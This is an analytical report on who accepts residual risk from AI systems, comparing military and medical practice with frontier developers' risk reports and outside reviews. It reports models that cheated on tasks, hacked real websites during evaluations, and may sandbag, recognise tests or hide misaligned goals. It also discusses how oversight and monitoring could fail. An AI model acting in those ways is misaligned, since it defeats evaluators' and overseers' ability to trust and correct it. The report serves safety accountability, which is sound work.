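JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is the UK Ministry of Defence's policy for the AI it develops, buys and uses. The ministry published the main directive in November 2024. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risk of each use. Higher-risk uses need more senior approval, and the most serious cases go to ministers.

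This resembles the American matrix but covers more concerns, such as bias and whether people can understand and control the system. An AI system also has to meet the ministry's ordinary safety rules. A targeting aid might therefore have an acceptable risk of malfunction and still need a minister's approval because of its purpose. The policy ties approval to a particular use, so a general-purpose model that is acceptable for summarising reports would need another assessment before anyone used it to select targets.

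### What frontier AI lacks

The American defence system works largely because the government is the customer. It employs the officials who accept the risk, has rights over the data in the contractor's hazard log, and can refuse delivery. A frontier AI developer sells to millions of people, none of whom can demand to see its hazard log. No one formally represents the people exposed to the risk, many of whom may never have used the model. A developer could appoint a user representative, but one it employs could not challenge its chief executive as an equal.

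English health care relies on organisations that can write a second safety case. Hospitals have clinicians and managers who can do this, and some large corporate customers of AI developers could too, but an individual subscriber could not. Clinical Safety Officers also belong to a regulated profession with a register, and AI safety staff have no equivalent. Because officers could lose their registration for serious misconduct, they have a reason to resist an employer who wants to play down a hazard.

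Medical device makers, like AI developers, accept the residual risk of their own products, but a regulator can keep a higher-risk device off the market. Frontier models do not need a regulator's approval before release in the United States, Britain or the EU.

A developer could adopt other features without an outside body. It could require a more senior signature for a larger risk, rate a risk as High when its analysis is missing, judge the total risk as well as each individual one, tell users what risk remains, and give every approval an end date. These rules would make decisions clearer but not independent, because all the signatories would still report to the same chief executive.

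| System | Who signs | At what risk level | On what document | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence, MIL-STD-882E | Acquisition executive | High | Risk acceptance in the hazard tracking system | For one configuration, use and environment; again if the risk rises |
| | Program or portfolio executive | Serious | The same | The same |
| | Programme manager | Medium and Low | The same | The same |
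| English health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Senior management, after review by a Clinical Safety Officer | Any level the organisation's criteria allow | Clinical safety case report | No fixed end date; updated as hazards emerge |
| Medical devices, ISO 14971 | People the manufacturer authorises | Each residual risk and the total | Risk management report | No fixed end date; reconsidered when new information arrives |
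| US federal computer systems, NIST | Authorizing official | Overall security and privacy risk | Authorisation decision | Until the stated end date, or subject to regular reviews |
| UK defence AI, JSP 936 | More senior as ethical risk rises, up to ministers | All levels | Ethical risk assessment, alongside the usual safety documents | For the assessed use |

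## What do frontier AI developers say about remaining risk, and who approves it?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though at Anthropic a second officer must also approve. Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal councils. Anthropic publishes regular reports that rate each catastrophic risk in words such as "very low". In August 2026 it raised several of those ratings, one after discovering that a safeguard it had relied on in February had been switched off for part of its traffic.

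### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic issued its first voluntary policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

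Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering at least four threats:

- Models could help people with basic scientific training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- Models could stand in for the few experts able to design new weapons of these kinds.
- Misaligned models, which act on goals their developer did not intend, could do lasting damage from inside an organisation that relies on them, such as an AI company.
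- Models could automate research so quickly that they upset the global balance of power.

For each threat, Anthropic has to analyse the residual risk, which it calls "remaining absolute risk" and defines as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". In its report, it must then assess the overall risk and make a risk-benefit determination, explaining whether and why the benefits to the world justify the risks. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from those in its previous report.

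Medical device makers also weigh risks against benefits, but a patient who accepts a risky heart valve also receives the benefit. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who have never used one, and the company that weighs the risks and benefits earns money if it goes ahead.

Anthropic's policy sets no level of risk at which the company must always stop. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

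### Absolute and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk one company adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. Absolute risk does not depend on competitors' models, but Anthropic has described it in two ways. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes it as the risk the world would face if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The July policy describes it as the risk left after Anthropic's own safeguards. An industry of ten similar companies could pose up to ten times the risk of one, so readers need to know which definition a rating uses.

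Companies' marginal risk figures can add up to much less than the absolute risk from their models, as an invented example shows. Five companies sell similar models, and there is a 1.1% chance each year that somebody will use one of them to cause a disaster. If any one company withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to another, and the chance would fall only to 1.08%. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is 0.02 percentage points. These five figures add up to only 0.1 points, but the whole 1.1% risk would disappear if all five companies withdrew their models.

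Anthropic argues for considering marginal risk because a careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe. In its view, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That could be true, but every competitor can make the same argument, and a company is poorly placed to judge whether withdrawing would do any good. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and thinks the best solution would probably be outside bodies with authority over all developers.

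In the meantime, Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it finds that the absolute risk from the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties make it harder to use marginal risk as a casual excuse, but Anthropic still judges whether they apply.

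### Who approves a Risk Report at Anthropic?

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two of them decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as the officer in October 2024.

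The people who approve the report at Anthropic then send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally only receive the decision, but both must approve the report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead.

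The US military sends larger risks to more senior officials, whereas Anthropic's approval rule depends on the kind of argument used to justify the risk. Under the policy's wording, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could accept a high risk alone if they justified it by its benefits, but they would need the board and the Trust if competitors' actions played a major role in the justification. The policy makes the officer responsible for judgement calls about its meaning, which could include what counts as a major role. The officer could therefore decide whether anyone else needs to approve. A simpler trigger, such as any rating above "low", would leave less to the officer's judgement.

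The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers and entitled it to regular briefings. Later versions reworded the thresholds for automated research and new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, that a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but looks harmless will change the threshold or find a way around it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger reasons for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold.

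Anthropic staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not judge whether it accepted too much risk.

### What the public version leaves out

Anthropic may remove material from the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason, which can be very general. In the February report, one appendix appears in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell what it was about.

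Anthropic has promised to give the full text to at least 200 employees. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it, but they now receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says some information may be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. This concern is reasonable, but the restriction means fewer people can check whether the public version gives a fair picture.

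Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging whether the conclusions are right. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) nevertheless assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on its own website. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

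### The ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February and its second, which runs to 186 pages, on 14 August. Most of the ratings rose:

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models, later renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
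| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change reported |

A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts only two increases because it treats the rating for automated research as having stayed at "low", but the February table lists it as "very low". The post also finds that Anthropic was noticeably less sure of this rating in August because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

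Anthropic based the February ratings mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It concluded that all four risks were low and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". However, it called the threat from new weapons "inherently uncertain" and acknowledged that it knew less about how governments and other AI companies used the model than about how its own staff did. In a note published the same month, it said that ruling out dangerous research abilities required judgements "more subjective than we would like". An outside review by METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

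The report came closest to a number when it described how serious sabotage could be. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50%. That increase is relative, so its size in absolute terms depends on the starting likelihood. A 50% increase adds 0.05 percentage points to a likelihood of 1 in 1,000, but 5 points to a likelihood of 1 in 10. Without a starting figure, a decision-maker cannot tell how much risk a "very low" chance of such an increase represents.

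Later documents show that verbal ratings can hide differences in risk. In a risk update covering a more capable model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both the old and new risks counted as "very low", so readers could not tell how much the risk had risen. The system card for two further models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the main text. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. A numerical error might have been just as easy to make, but readers could have checked the number against the calculation.

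### The filter that was switched off

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations, to stop people getting help with biological weapons. These classifiers were among the main safeguards in the February report. Anthropic later discovered that they had not been working on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of unscreened exchanges at 133 million.

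According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked for eleven months from May 2025. This affected a pool of about 50,000 contractors. Outside firms had hired and vetted them, many of which could not have kept out even an unsophisticated bad actor.

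When Anthropic found the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the old exchanges for dangerous biological content. The model flagged 1,197 exchanges, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. People read those 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the exchanges that mattered.

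The same report disclosed a separate incident. In April 2026, workers at a data-labelling contractor obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, which was not public. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but it had been open for weeks and the warning came from outside the company.

The classifiers were still off when the February report came out, so its approvers had accepted a risk based on an assumption that was already false for part of the traffic. In August, Anthropic raised the rating and said it was now more likely that there were other problems of this kind that it didn't know about. That conclusion is right, because although the search found little sign of harm from the gap itself, the gap showed that Anthropic could be wrong about whether its safeguards were on. The rule that Anthropic must report departures from its stated safeguards probably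 helped make the mistake public. A system card for a single new model might never have mentioned it.

### Why the misalignment rating rose to "low"

The misalignment rating rose for a different reason. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz reports that during Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

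The argument in the August report divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the risk is:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic estimates these terms in words rather than numbers. It argues, for example, that broad, severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that depends on circumstances. If "likely" means 60%, 40% of the harm gets through, compared with 5% if it means 95%. Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it.

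Anthropic concluded that these claims together made the risk "very low", but rated it "low" because the company had become less certain. It gave the same rating in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, again because of the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In effect, Anthropic added a margin in case its argument was wrong, much as Ord and colleagues recommend, but did not put a number on it. Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating, and points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", so the total could hardly be lower.

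The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four limitations of this argument:

- The models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances might be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

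These admissions are useful because each identifies something that would weaken the case. The first is the most serious because, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. Decision-makers should therefore know that several seemingly separate reasons for confidence share this weak point.

Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the report's misalignment section, with access to confidential documents and much of the company's internal messaging. The review took 24 minutes. It found the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts justified, because a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed. That criticism is specific and useful, but the general endorsement is weaker evidence because a model capable of hiding its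 goals could also have written it.

The two misalignment ratings also cover different things. In February, the threat included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had excluded these, so the rating rose even though the category had narrowed. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the four main threats. Incidents in cyber tests made Anthropic less sure about misalignment, but the Risk Report gives no rating for the damage a cyberattack could do.

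The report covers some models that the public cannot use. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release one of them, Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its best public model. Keeping it internal rules out misuse by customers, but someone still has to accept the risk of sabotage, even though there is no launch to approve. Anthropic thinks this risk is greatest where AI companies rely heavily on their own models.

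### OpenAI: an advisory group and the chief executive

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, responsible for accepting residual risk. The framework tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and self-improvement. Before release, a model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development.

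OpenAI staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews both and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can reject its advice. A board safety committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

The advice and the decision therefore come from different people, which should make it easier to see when the chief executive has overruled the experts. Outsiders would benefit only if OpenAI published the recommendation, which the framework does not require. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive must both approve a report, so an objection from the officer should be enough to stop it, whereas OpenAI's group can only advise.

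OpenAI has its own version of the marginal risk argument. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework does not require board approval for such a decision.

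OpenAI has sometimes assumed the worse case when the evidence was unclear. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having High biological capability and applied the stronger safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This resembles the American military rule that unfinished analysis counts as high risk, but OpenAI was making a judgement about one product. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, so some details of the 2025 arrangement may be out of date.

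### Google DeepMind: three councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches one. The company then writes a response plan. The February 2025 version of the framework names three bodies that might approve the plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council.

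The framework lists these councils as examples joined by "and/or", so a reader cannot tell which council will decide in a given case, or whether more than one must agree. In 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. A council can bring in more kinds of expertise than one executive, but when several councils might have approved a release, it is harder to find out afterwards who accepted the risk.

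In September 2025, Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to extend safety case reviews to some large internal deployments. It also said that its assessments included explicit decisions about whether a risk was acceptable. Publishing those decisions would let outsiders see what role a safety case had played in them, which Barrett and colleagues could not establish for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

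Google DeepMind also says its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic has required extra reporting and approval for arguments based on what other companies do, whereas Google's caveat applies to the framework in general.

### Do Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon name a risk owner?

Of these four, only xAI uses the term. In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, it says it intends to assign risk owners to areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it does not name the owners.

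xAI also gives numerical acceptance criteria, which the other developers mostly avoid. One is that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests that they are supposed to refuse. The number is clear, but it describes performance on a test and not the probability of harm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

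Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, gives the decision to deploy a model to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive a recommendation that sets out the case for deployment, including that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. This comes close to a formal risk acceptance, but outsiders would have to work out who the officers are, and delegation makes that harder.

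Amazon's framework of the same month is more specific about who must be told. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the evaluation goes to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. The vice-president has an obvious interest in releasing it, so the security officer's view matters, but Amazon does not say that the officer can block a release.

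Meta's framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to "a leadership team", which can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta includes marginal risk in the definition of its most serious category, which applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that gives attackers the same help as a competitor's might therefore fall outside the category, no matter how dangerous both models are.

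None of the seven frameworks makes a named individual responsible for accepting the risk. Naming a position is often nearly as good, because people can look up who held it on the day of the decision. They can't do that when the responsibility is given to "senior leadership" or "a leadership team".

| Developer and version | Named person | Named office | Committee or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
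| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Chief executive, or a delegate, accepts residual risk | Safety Advisory Group advises; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None | None | One or more of three councils, or a similar body |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | None | An unspecified leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | None | Risk owners for particular areas, who manage the risk | Not specified |
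| Microsoft, February 2025 | None | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified |
| Amazon, February 2025 | None | Senior vice-president and chief security officer receive the evaluation | Senior leadership decides |

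## What do outside reviewers find when they check the stated limits?

Outside reviewers tend to find more fault with a developer's reasons than with its conclusion. Six people who reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case found that its writers listed many of their own doubts without estimating how serious any of them was. In three reviews, the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that a risk was very low, but in one it added that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR's questions also exposed two mistakes in what Anthropic had told it.

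### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. They argued only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, so they could avoid the harder task of proving that its goals were good.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a two-step argument. Google DeepMind first claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One was stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight had historically stopped less skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. The other was basic situational awareness, which means that the model knows facts about itself and its deployment, uses them, and looks for more.

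Google DeepMind then claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, based on the model's results in five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, and Google DeepMind had already noted ten of them. Five of those ten concern oversight:

- A model might have some superhuman skill that people cannot follow well enough to supervise.
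- It might act faster than people can.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, and so need less stealth.
- People might check a model's work less carefully than a colleague's, especially when there is a lot of it.
- Commercial pressure might lead the company to weaken its oversight.

The other five concern the tests. Each set of tests might be too hard or too specific to show what a model could do in a real setting. Each might also understate the model's abilities, for instance because the model recognised a test or deliberately did badly. The human scores used for comparison were also few and noisy. The reviewers praised the case as unusually open about its weak points for a public justification of deploying a frontier model.

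### What the safety case left undefined

Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published documents, which they examined using Assurance 2.0.

The reviewers could not tell how much harm counted as "severe". Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that this was for society to decide. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. They counted more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident as severe, in addition to their $1 billion threshold for losses.

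The reviewers also could not tell what system the case covered. "AI model" could mean the language model alone or include the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a deployed system with eleven parts, including the staff who set its tasks, the monitors and the logs. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these parts, the language model, but the others can supply information or access that the model could not obtain by itself.

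"Internal deployment" was just as unclear. It might mean only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and whose products billions of people use. The paper did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purpose, or who would oversee it, so a manager asked to accept the risk could not have worked out who was exposed to it.

Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but it did not tie this period to anything measurable. The reviewers wanted it to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They had particular reason to worry about the case expiring, because customers want models that plan well and understand their situation, and the developer was working to improve some of these abilities, whose absence made the model safe.

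The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. In the diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument in the text is mostly about harm through scheming, and the claim in the abstract is only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be deliberate, because Google DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent any severe harm. Even so, someone who read only the diagram would accept a broader claim than the evidence supports.

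The reviewers could not find some of the evidence cited in the diagram. The diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" to support the premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The paper contained neither, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. For the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness, the diagram cited "expert consensus". The consensus consisted of two sources, one of which also describes alignment failures that need no situational awareness.

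### Why a listed doubt is not yet an accepted risk

Google DeepMind described its defeaters as important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the defeaters acceptable residual risks. But it had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that if a case has unmitigated defeaters, "the residual risks cannot be accepted".

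This follows from Assurance 2.0, which lets a defeater stay in a case only after someone has investigated it and shown that it matters little. Until the developer estimates how likely each defeater is to be right and how much harm would follow if it were, nobody knows how much risk they would be accepting.

Because the estimates are missing, readers can't tell from the published list how likely it is that at least one defeater is right. In an invented example with ten independent defeaters, that chance is 18% if each has a 2% chance of being right, but only 1% if each has a 0.1% chance.

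The reviewers' rule is probably too strict if taken literally. Under the American military standard, unfinished software analysis makes a risk High, but a sufficiently senior official may still accept it. Google's leaders could likewise have accepted an unexamined defeater, provided that they recorded their reasons and treated the risk as potentially large, since nobody had measured it.

The most awkward of these defeaters is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model that hides an ability can produce the same test results as one that lacks it. The reviewers objected that Google DeepMind named this problem, gave no argument for ruling it out, and then relied on the results as if it had given one.

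### How well did the tests support the claims?

When they weighed the test results as evidence, the reviewers used five verbal ratings, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
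| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The safety case depends on the bottom row. A model might have situational awareness and still fail a test for it because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. The tests record whether the model acted on what it knew, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but does not act on it.

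The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted these nine as one kind of test, which left about three kinds in total. Of the five stealth tests, they thought only two provided much support. One of the others found that models could sway people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, but the reviewers thought it measured persuasion more than stealth.

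They argued that systems able to cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system from the outside. Better tests of the same type would therefore not have satisfied them. They also wanted other evidence, such as records of how the developer built the model and how the organisation manages safety.

### Was it a research paper or the basis for a decision?

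The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision but acknowledged that it may never have been meant for one. The published documents support both readings. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case when reporting that the model had not reached an alert threshold, which suggests that the case influenced the decision. Google DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, which suggests that the case was research.

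If the paper was research, some of the criticism is unfair, because research papers aren't expected to include a hazard log or a full description of the deployed system. The findings about the three kinds of test and the diagram that cites nonexistent examples still apply. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. They also said their countercases show that the conclusion is unproven, not that severe harm will occur.

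The reviewers were partly testing whether Assurance 2.0 works for this purpose, and they concluded that it does. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped devise the method, and some of the team had not worked on safety cases before. These facts weaken the endorsement of the method more than they weaken the findings, which anyone can check against the published paper.

### GPT-5: declaring what the evaluator took on trust

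METR usually works much more closely with the developer than Barrett's team did, which brings a different problem. In August 2025 it published an evaluation of whether OpenAI's GPT-5 or its near successors might pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but the review also helped persuade METR that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

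That inference works only if the written reasoning fairly reflects how the model reached its answers. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, their absence would mean little. METR could not see the training, so it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

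METR's conclusion therefore depends partly on assurances from the company whose model it was judging. METR was right to disclose this, because readers now know what would undermine the conclusion. But they cannot fully examine the assurances. Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from the public report when he replied to a reader's question about the evaluation, and the list included further details and specific language about the checklist. He added that none of the redactions affected the conclusions, but readers have to trust METR on that, just as they have to trust OpenAI's answers.

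METR later published a similar checklist of ten assumptions that it had sent to Anthropic. The developer has to confirm, for example, that:

- it did nothing in training that would silently reduce a relevant capability
- it did not penalise the model for writing down thoughts about deception or other misaligned behaviour
- it never saw the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and ran monitoring that should have caught this
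- METR's access was good enough to match the best performance the developer had seen internally

Any developer could put such a list of assumptions in its own safety case, with evidence beside each item.

### Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on goals of their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They rated it very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and one by METR, as practice for requirements it might later set for itself.

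For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had two months, the unredacted text, and staff who answered its questions. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and its assessment of all nine routes to sabotage, and thought the redactions were reasonable. But it called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic did much the same in a system card the following year, so reviewers seem no better than developers at using these words consistently.

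METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a dangerous goal would probably show up in what it wrote. METR replied that a model might act on such a goal almost by instinct, without writing it down. METR also thought Opus 4 might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic allowed, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, mostly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage.

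In its first answer to the checklist, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer was presumably honest, but it was unreliable, and nobody would have known if METR had accepted it without following up. This is a reason to be cautious about any assurance that a developer gives without being asked how it knows.

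Several other points remained unverified, including Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", which METR could not directly check. These estimates measure how far one model's training was scaled up from another's, after allowing for better methods, and they helped Anthropic argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That volunteer's account was broadly consistent with the answers, though one interview is a weak check on a large company.

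An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in Anthropic's report. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some problems in the meantime. Corrections made before publication improve a developer's report, but they also mean the public sees less of what was wrong.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

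METR handled the next report better. It reviewed the text it received on 11 February and a revised version from 3 March, then published both reviews, so readers can see that the revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones (METR, 2026).

METR reviewed the revised text in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but this time it had two major objections. It thought Anthropic had overrated its tests of the model's goals and had provided very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own.

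Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain". METR knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected that there might be more. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it did not look for cheating in the same way both times. It also expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests.

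METR could doubt this claim and still accept the conclusion, partly because it agreed that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to carry out ambitious harmful plans. The public had also been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. This was good evidence for a reviewer in March, but whoever approved the release could not have had it, and a risk acceptance has to rest on what people know when they sign.

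The review also found a missing assumption. Anthropic's 2025 report stated that its argument depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards and so give the model more opportunity for sabotage. The 2026 report omitted this condition, even though part of the argument still relied on it, and METR asked for it to be restored. Every approver could check for such omissions by comparing the lists of assumptions in successive editions, which takes very little time.

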